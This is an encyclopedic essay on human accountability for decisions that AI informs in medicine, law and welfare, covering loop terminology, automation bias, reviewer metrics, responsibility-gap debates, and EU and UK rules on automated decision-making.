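# Human accountability for decisions about life, health and reputation that AI informs

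## What does it mean for a person to decide when AI gives the advice?

Human accountability for decisions informed by artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person has a duty to explain and justify those decisions to others, and to bear consequences if they were wrong. Hospitals, insurers, banks, schools, courts, police forces and armies now use AI to produce a score, a label, a draft or a recommendation about an individual. This output is called decision support when a person receives it and then makes the decision. The reviewer is the person with the formal power to accept or change the output, and an override is a decision to depart from it. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people.

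*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a routine appointment in which an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. The doctor finds a nodule, or lump, and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

The AI and the doctor can disagree like this without the AI being broken or the doctor careless. *The current landscape of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid nodules* discusses one of the tools that grade the cancer risk of thyroid nodules. *The human variable* (2026) points out that doctors' readings of thyroid ultrasound differ with experience and scanning technique, so the endocrinologist has some reason to doubt both the AI's flag and the human reading that disagrees with it.

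Suppose the doctor accepts the flag and orders a biopsy, in which a needle draws cells from the nodule. If the nodule was a cyst, the patient has gone through an unnecessary procedure and a worrying wait, and may go on to harmful treatment. The doctor faces few consequences for this mistake. Now suppose the doctor overrides the flag. The doctor then has to document the decision, reassure the patient, and justify in writing why the biopsy was skipped. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may face a legal claim for the delay. The doctor therefore has more to lose from a wrong override than from a wrong acceptance, and even a correct override takes extra time. Reviewers outside medicine face the same pressure. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, operators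 may decline to override because they fear the consequences if the output later proves correct.

### What happens if the person does nothing

In the thyroid case, the software only advises, and no biopsy takes place until the doctor orders one. A clinic could instead set up the same tool to queue a biopsy order and send it at six o'clock unless the doctor cancels it. It could also have the tool book the biopsy without any doctor looking at the scan. The algorithm and its output would be the same in all three setups, but if the doctor did nothing, the biopsy would go ahead only in the second and third.

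The American Medical Association (AMA) draws similar lines in *CPT Appendix S*, its guide to wording the codes US doctors use to report their services, revised in May 2026. At Level I, the software makes a recommendation, which a physician must implement or reject. At Level II, the software must give the physician a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. The AMA classes all three levels as "autonomous", so a patient can learn little from that word alone about who decides. Even at Level III, a physician watches the software's performance. The emergency braking of a self-driving car is a better example of a decision that AI makes alone. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the braking happens too fast for a person to correct, though someone can set its sensitivity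 beforehand.

Most writers describe these arrangements by placing the person somewhere around a "loop". The term comes from control engineering, where a sensor informs a controller, the controller moves a machine, and the sensor picks up the result. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that a one-off decision about a person has no such loop, because the outcome does not routinely return to the sources of the information. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, adds that people who use the term often don't say which loop they mean.

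*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a usage in which a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors a running system and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux distinguish "in" from "on" by asking what would happen without the person. If the person is in the loop, nothing takes effect until they act, whereas a system with a person on the loop runs by default unless that person stops or redirects it. By this test, a doctor whose signature is required is in the loop, however routine signing becomes. If the order instead goes out at six o'clock unless the doctor intervenes, the doctor is on the loop, even if the two screens look almost the same.

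The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, treats it as another name for "on the loop", while AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls the broadest role "human-in-command". The distinction between being on the loop and holding this broader role is worth keeping because a person on the loop can stop a current patient's biopsy, while someone who reads a quarterly audit can only change what happens to later patients.

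Requiring a person to approve every case gives the tightest control, but it is slow, and reviewers with heavy caseloads start to rubber-stamp. Reviewing cases in aggregate is practical at high volume, but it reveals harm to individuals late. Organisations can combine these approaches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sketches a hospital where radiologists check the AI's marks on head scans, a senior radiologist audits the radiologists' decisions, and safety officers watch for drift, a change in the system's performance over time.

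A gate does not guarantee a judgment, though. A doctor who approves every flag unread is in the loop, and every patient would fare exactly the same if the clinic removed the approve button. That is nominal review. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output chiefly because a machine produced it. Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the case and the output and can change the result before it takes effect. (Legislators and courts have their own tests for this.)

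Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached a view independently. A judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending can still weigh the file, the hearing and the law. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality overlay sees tissue boundaries that would be invisible without it, and has no separate picture to compare them with. The endocrinologist, like the judge, could form a view without the tool. If the tool had coloured the nodule red before the doctor looked, there might have been no disagreement to resolve, and it would be hard to say whose judgment the biopsy rested on.

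### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the doctor accepts the AI's flag. The biopsy result is unclear, a surgeon removes part of the thyroid, and the laboratory finds a harmless cyst. People asked who is responsible may give different answers because they are answering different questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates the main questions, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

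*Causing the outcome* is the easiest condition to meet. A person need only be *a* cause, which Porter and colleagues define as a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The engineers who trained the model, the managers who bought it, the doctor and the surgeon all meet this condition. The software does too, although Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally responsible or legally liable.

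A person *deserves moral blame* only if they also could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. A doctor who examined the nodule properly and had good reason to take the flag seriously helped to cause the operation but may deserve no blame for it. An engineer who knew that the tool mistook cysts for tumours and kept quiet would deserve a good deal of blame, even without having met the patient.

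A person can *owe an explanation* without having done wrong, because others can reasonably ask for the reasons behind a voluntary act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that Nissenbaum and Kuflik, among others, regard this answerability as a crucial part of responsibility, one that people overlook when they ask only who must pay. Here the doctor owes the patient an explanation of why a biopsy seemed right, but probably cannot explain why the model scored a cyst so high. The model's provider has to explain that, and the hospital has to explain why it installed the tool.

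*Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, a patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Someone can be liable without having done anything blameworthy. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and under strict product liability a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. In the thyroid case, the hospital could therefore have to pay compensation, while the engineer deserves the blame and the doctor has to explain the decision.

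If the doctor instead overrides the tool and the nodule turns out to be cancer, the tool's output was correct, and the doctor's decision stands out as the cause of the delay. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) proposes that the designer is responsible for the AI's design and performance, and the treating physician for acting on its output. This leaves open what the hospital owed. Porter and colleagues add role-responsibility, the duties that come with a job, and hold that such duties should be achievable with the support available. A hospital that gives its doctors a few seconds to review each flag has assigned them a duty that nobody could carry out.

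### Harms that are hard to undo

Life is at stake when AI searches head scans for bleeding, an example from Gaube and colleagues, because a missed bleed delays urgent treatment. The thyroid patient's health is at stake because no later correction can restore the tissue the surgeon removed. For reputation, the EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. An officer may assess the match afterwards and release the person, but release does little to repair their reputation with neighbours or an employer who saw the arrest.

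A bank can return a wrongly charged fee with interest, but compensation for harm to life, health or reputation only substitutes for what the person lost. The timing of review therefore matters a great deal. The PDPC lists the reversibility of harm and people's ability to obtain recourse among the factors an organisation may consider when deciding how closely to involve humans.

### Automation bias

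Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to rely on the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. People stop looking for information themselves because they rely on the system's check. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

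A reviewer who relies too heavily on AI can make two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes clinicians who follow incorrect AI advice despite having information that contradicts it. The endocrinologist would make this error by ordering a biopsy of a flagged nodule that plainly looked like a cyst. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the doctor might be busy with the flagged nodule and miss a small tumour on the other side of the gland that the tool left unmarked. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because the record may contain no alert or disagreement.

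Agreement with the software is not itself evidence of bias, because a reviewer who accepts every output of a tool that happens to be right every time has made no mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite failing, in which people who trust the system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs.

### Measuring the reviewer

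Judging a reviewer therefore takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, including omissions such as an unflagged tumour. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that both are necessary because a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. For example, a doctor who overrode every AI output would have a perfect catch rate despite also changing all the correct ones.

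Papers use different labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the probability of accepting correct advice and "false alarm rate" for the probability of accepting incorrect advice, so a high false alarm rate there means a low catch rate.

Some invented figures show how the two numbers interact. Take 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 10 are wrong. A doctor who corrects 6 of the 10 has a catch rate of 60 per cent. If the same doctor also overturns 9 of the 90 correct outputs, the false override rate is 10 per cent, and 13 decisions end up wrong, against 10 if the clinic had simply followed the tool. In general, where $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $C$ the catch rate and $F$ the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only if

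$$\frac{C}{F} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

The catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate if the tool errs one time in ten, and more than 99 times if it errs one time in a hundred.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Skill is $d' = \Phi^{-1}(C) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The three invented doctors below review the same 100 outputs with almost the same skill, a $d'$ of about 1.5.

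| Readiness to override | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 2% | about 9 |
| Middling | 60% | 10% | 13 |
| High | 80% | 24% | about 24 |

Only the doctor who rarely objects makes fewer errors than the tool's 10. But this count treats all errors alike. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy, a doctor should be more reluctant to dismiss a flag than to question a clean result. Measuring both rates also requires knowing which judgments were correct, and it may take years to learn whether a nodule that nobody biopsied was cancerous.

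The quality of the final decisions can be judged by comparing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, and they consider this a more demanding aim than having a person detect the system's errors or take over when it fails. Suppose that the middling doctor, who makes 87 correct decisions out of 100 with the tool, would make 80 without it. Together they make seven more correct decisions than the doctor alone, but three fewer than the tool alone. A trial that compared doctors only with and without AI would show the improvement over the doctor alone but not the shortfall against the tool alone.

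## Why should a person have to answer for the decision?

Writers who want a person to answer for decisions that AI informs give four main reasons. People harmed by a decision can demand an explanation. Without a human decision-maker, there may be nobody to blame. A life-altering decision calls for a respect that machines cannot show. Many decisions also depend on values as well as facts. Some of these reasons support a much stronger conclusion than others.

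### What the person harmed can demand

A widely shared slide, supposedly from IBM training in 1979, says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The evidence for its origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding it, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further reference. The evidence is firmer for an older IBM slogan, "Machines should work. People should think.", which Morris (2025), in *Motto Origin*, found in an advertisement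 from about 1967. The slide may well be genuine, but it matters more for its argument than as a record of what IBM taught.

With a missing premise supplied, the argument runs:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, that person has a claim to reasons from somebody who will face consequences if the reasons are bad.
2. A computer cannot face consequences.
3. Therefore somebody other than the computer must answer for the decision.

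The slide's conclusion that the computer must not decide at all depends on a further premise, that only whoever made a decision can answer for it. That premise is doubtful, since employers routinely answer for their employees' decisions.

The first premise fits a standard definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adopts for public bodies. Besides the duty to explain and the risk of consequences, Bovens's definition includes a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. An insurer's chatbot could write a fluent explanation of why it refused a claim, but it would lose nothing if a court found the explanation worthless. People also want more than an explanation. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* points out that we express our reactions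 to harm partly to get an apology and a change in behaviour.

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, considers the slide basically incorrect. Masley argues that social punishment is only a clumsy way to prevent harm, and that engineers can monitor and reprogram a computer far more thoroughly than anyone could a person. Masley wrote after a Waymo driverless car ran over a cat in San Francisco, and estimated that human drivers probably hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate, whereas a driverless car carries cameras and its company's name.

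This is a good objection to the assumption that human decision-makers are easy to call to account. But it concerns preventing future harm, and retraining a model does not give a patient it has already harmed any reasons for the decision. A comment under Masley's essay adds that a driver's account of an accident, even if partly reconstructed, draws on thinking that took place, while an AI's account may be a plausible story unconnected with its computation. The Waymo example also depends on a company that people can complain to and that loses money from bad publicity, so Masley has described a company answering for its computer.

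Some philosophers reject the second premise. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that they can be, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions a proposal by List that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. But an organisation has money to lose and managers who can lose their jobs. Blaming software or hardware would do little for the person harmed because, according to *Find the Gap*, they lack the moral and emotional experiences that would make them vulnerable to blame.

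### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because nobody had enough knowledge or control. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. With ordinary machines, Matthias explains, the operating manual divides responsibility between maker and user. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is, because the user could not have expected that. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this division, since its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither party supplied. Matthias's argument can be set out as follows:

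1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore some of the harm that learning machines do is nobody's responsibility.

Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

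One of Matthias's examples is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis may suffer financially and emotionally, but Matthias thinks the programmer does not deserve blame for choosing the less dangerous kind of error. In a footnote, Matthias also rejects the idea of having a pathologist check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program was meant for places without a pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert beside it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

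That answer suits a remote clinic but not most decision support, which by definition goes to a person who then decides. Where an expert is available, the remedy is possible again, but the expert must also meet the conditions in the first premise. A doctor who has a few seconds for each scan may have no more knowledge or control than the programmer, so nominal review does not close the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. In the scenario that *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error and acts for reasons of its own. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and writes that killing people with nobody responsible treats them like vermin.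 He concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unjust because it leaves nobody who can bear that responsibility.

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, each with a different thing missing:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Nobody involved in an automated car's crash could individually have predicted or prevented it |
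| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a tool reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not explain errors in software that allocates welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | A technology manager sincerely believes that reducing a product's harms is someone else's job |

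A remedy for one gap in accountability may not help with another. A more explainable model would help the doctor talk to the patient, but it wouldn't make the manager feel morally responsible. A compensation scheme could pay the crash victim and still leave the welfare claimant without an explanation of the decision.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that the gaps existed before learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations can produce harms to which many people contribute a little and for which no individual deserves blame. AI makes this worse by adding participants and making what they produce together harder to understand. Matthias seems to have moved toward a similar view. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

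### Does the gap exist, and does it do harm?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. If so, Matthias's first premise treats control as a more rigid condition than it is. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny the gap. They argue that some harms are blameless and that, where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the more important problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

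Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps may exist but argues that they would be rarer and less harmful than critics fear. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame for carelessness, even though they could not have predicted the vehicle's exact behaviour. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to specify such cases.

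The most common worry is that people who cannot justly be blamed will stop taking care. Königs replies that careless people can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished, so they still have a reason to take care. It may even be fair to make people pay for damage they caused when they are not to blame for it.

In reply to Sparrow's case, Königs notes that the usual rules of war forbid attacks on civilians, disproportionate harm and needlessly harmful means. An attack keeps or breaks these rules regardless of whether anyone is responsible for it. Königs also argues that a government could show respect for the dead with a monument, and that the strongest way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. The monument is the weaker part of this reply, because a government could use it to express regret but not to explain to the families of the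 surrendering soldiers why the soldiers died.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is largely about what "gap" means. Königs defines a gap without requiring anyone to want a culprit, and says that if a gap had to be a problem by definition, the conclusion would be that there are no gaps.

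It is harder to say what counts as due care. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as technically feasible and fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci respond that people still dispute whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. Until such standards exist, Königs's test will often give no clear answer, because nobody can say whether the hospital that installed a tool was careless.

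The critics have narrowed Matthias's responsibility gap to harms that occur despite proper care, but most of their replies are about blame. Even if the doctor, hospital and software supplier were all blameless, a patient may be unable to find out why a surgeon removed part of a healthy thyroid.

### Respect for the person judged

The first two arguments deal mainly with decisions that go wrong. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something is lost even when the AI reaches the same decision as a human expert:

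1. Someone facing a life-altering decision deserves recognition respect, the respect due to people simply because they are human moral agents.
2. Showing that respect means bearing the moral weight: a decision-maker has to endorse the judgment for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for that person's life.
3. AI cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and a share in human vulnerability.
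4. Therefore leaving the decision to AI fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka concentrates on people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to a particular defendant or patient. Handing their decisions to a computer is also a loss for them. A judge who has to pass each sentence personally may come to see that the law is too harsh, but someone who merely reports a computer's output has less reason to ask whether it is. Susienka fears that citizens will eventually stop feeling responsible for what their society does.

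Susienka takes the argument too far in objecting that AI judges people by statistics about others, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Doctors prescribe a drug because it helped earlier patients, and a forecast from similar cases may be the best evidence available about a patient. It would be more reasonable to insist that someone check whether those cases really are similar to the patient's.

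It is also unclear how much this kind of respect should weigh against other goods. Königs, replying to Sparrow, says that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect. Susienka could answer that respect is part of what a doctor owes the patient, not only a message, but that would not show that respect outweighs a life. If an AI made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, many patients might prefer it. Susienka allows for some such cases, including people who would choose an AI judge because human courts have a history of treating them unfairly.

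*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) suggests, by contrast, that when every option sacrifices something important, handing the choice to a machine can spare people part of the burden of making it. A doctor deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed might welcome that relief. But Susienka thinks such a decision should affect the decision-maker emotionally. The patient who loses the bed also gains nothing from the doctor's relief.

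An official with two hundred files to clear by the end of the day might approve an AI's recommendation to refuse someone a life-saving treatment without reading the file. The official is human and could in principle understand what the refusal means, but the approval fails Susienka's standard because reporting an AI's conclusion without endorsing it is not bearing its weight. An official who skimmed files before computers existed would also fail. The argument therefore does not support nominal review, and anyone who accepts it must also accept smaller caseloads. Susienka doubts that the power to override is enough, since pressure to conform makes overrides unlikely and the process still distances the decision-maker from the person affected.

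In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI. Ji thinks it matters just as much whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. A careful official who never hears from the applicant could pass most tests of good review without meeting this standard.

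### Values and one patient's circumstances

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a more practical case in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. Their argument concerns what happens next:

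1. Choosing tests and treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, so there is no single correct answer.
2. Real patients often differ from those in clinical trials, in their other illnesses, their circumstances or their goals, so good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer.
3. Someone must answer for that departure, and AI cannot take ownership of the result.
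4. Therefore the doctor must remain accountable for the decision, however accurate the AI becomes.

Two patients with the same suspicious thyroid nodule may want different things. One cannot bear the thought of an untreated cancer and wants surgery. The other is a singer who fears that surgery could damage their voice and would rather wait. A better estimate of the cancer risk would help both of them, but each would still have to choose.

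However, the values in this example are the patients' own. The premise shows that somebody has to find out what each patient wants and choose a treatment that fits, and a doctor who imposes a personal attitude to risk does this badly. An AI system could do part of this work by asking about the patient's priorities. Parsons and Rodman's case for the doctor therefore depends more on the third premise.

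They argue there that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that one who expects to see the patient again also considers their relationship. But the clinician's decision may not be better for it. The endocrinologist who could be sued for dismissing a flag, but faces few consequences for a needless biopsy, has a reason to order the biopsy whether or not the patient needs it. Having something to lose improves a doctor's decisions only if the mistakes that harm the patient also harm the doctor.

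Parsons and Rodman also write that the doctor's ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. Signing an AI's treatment plan is not enough to meet this condition, and many hospitals could fail it.

### Answering for a decision without taking it

Some lawyers and policy-makers have proposed "electronic personhood", which would make an AI system a legal person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such proposals may underestimate the importance of keeping people morally responsible for what AI does. If a hospital could name its software as the legal person at fault, a patient might win the case but have nobody to collect damages from. A person could still be responsible without approving each decision, by setting the rules for many decisions and answering for the results.

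Someone can be required to answer for every serious decision without a person having to make each one. A clinic whose tool books biopsies without a doctor looking at the scan could appoint a manager to explain disputed bookings, correct mistakes and compensate patients for needless procedures, and could dismiss the manager for doing this badly. Patients would have someone to question who also faces consequences. This would satisfy the argument from answerability, although no person made the original decision.

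An organisation or its insurer could also cover harms that are nobody's fault. Matthias mentions that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxation and insurance. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague propose that the people involved with opaque medical AI voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. They consider the use of such AI in healthcare permissible on that condition.

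Organisations can be poor at answering for their decisions, though. *Find the Gap* observes that people inside them are often shielded from those they harm. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviews, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". The clinic's manager would therefore have to be identified by name, and have enough information to explain a booking and the authority to reverse it. Payment alone would not be enough either, because an insurer that settles every wrongly refused claim but cannot say why it refused them has not answered to its customers.

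Susienka's argument, and to a lesser extent Parsons and Rodman's, comes closer to requiring that a person make the decision. Both arguments cover only some cases, and Susienka would leave public debate to decide which. Both would allow a bank to automate decisions about small overdrafts and answer for its mistakes. A court that let software impose a life sentence could publish its reasons and compensate anyone wrongly imprisoned. But if Susienka is right, it would still owe the defendant a judge who understood what the sentence meant.

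## What does the law count as real human involvement?

Most laws on this subject test whether a person took enough part in a decision for it to count as a human one, not whether they made it more accurate. If they did too little, the person affected by the decision may gain a right to an explanation, to an appeal, or to refuse the automated decision. An organisation that passes the test owes the person affected less, so it has a reason to describe a nominal review as meaningful.

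### The EU's limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting an online credit application has a similarly significant one. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

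Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, one click by an employee is not enough to escape the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

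The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

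Article 22 can therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice did not explain how much less influence a score could have before a lender no longer "draws strongly" on it, so a bank whose officers depart from the score in one case out of five cannot be sure whether Article 22 applies.

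In February 2025 the court also ruled that a company must explain to the person the procedure and principles it actually applied in their case (C-203/22). Rijo notes that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer.

Regulators have an easier case when nobody reviewed the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Because the regulator found these decisions fully automated, the case gives little guidance on how much human review would have been enough.

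Article 22 has not changed, but the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025. The Commission's version would list when organisations *may* take solely automated decisions, and would let them rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. Liberties, a civil liberties group, warned that the change could increase the use of automated decisions in areas such as welfare. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which Parliament and the Council must negotiate.

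### The UK's test and its draft guidance

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later reversed the default rule against solely automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most such decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about significant ones and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

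A decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026). The ICO says the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take account of the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The review must come before the decision takes effect.

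The reviewer should do all this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The ICO gives a modest example of sufficient involvement, in which an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

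This guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described ICO guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice. Ministers could change the test sooner, because Article 22D lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

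The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets a parallel test for police and other law enforcement bodies, with an exemption. A force can withhold the usual safeguards where this is necessary, for example, to avoid prejudicing an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. By then the decision may already have taken effect, and it may be too late to protect someone's reputation.

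### A duty to find out whether the AI is reliable

The UK safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when an official properly reviews the AI's advice. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of public law still applies. It comes from a 1976 ruling about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had abandoned its predecessor's plan to make its grammar schools comprehensive, and it had little time left to select pupils. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

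Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The requirement to take those steps is now known as the Tameside duty. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not made adequate inquiries into whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq would extend the inquiry beyond the facts of the case to the AI system. Suppose a council officer uses an AI score to decide which families need urgent housing, and reads each file, so there is meaningful human involvement. If the council has never checked whether the score works for families like these, reading the files carefully may not make up for that. On Huq's argument, the more heavily the officer relies on the score, the more the council should find out about how suitable and reliable it is. The law firm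 Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* likewise warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

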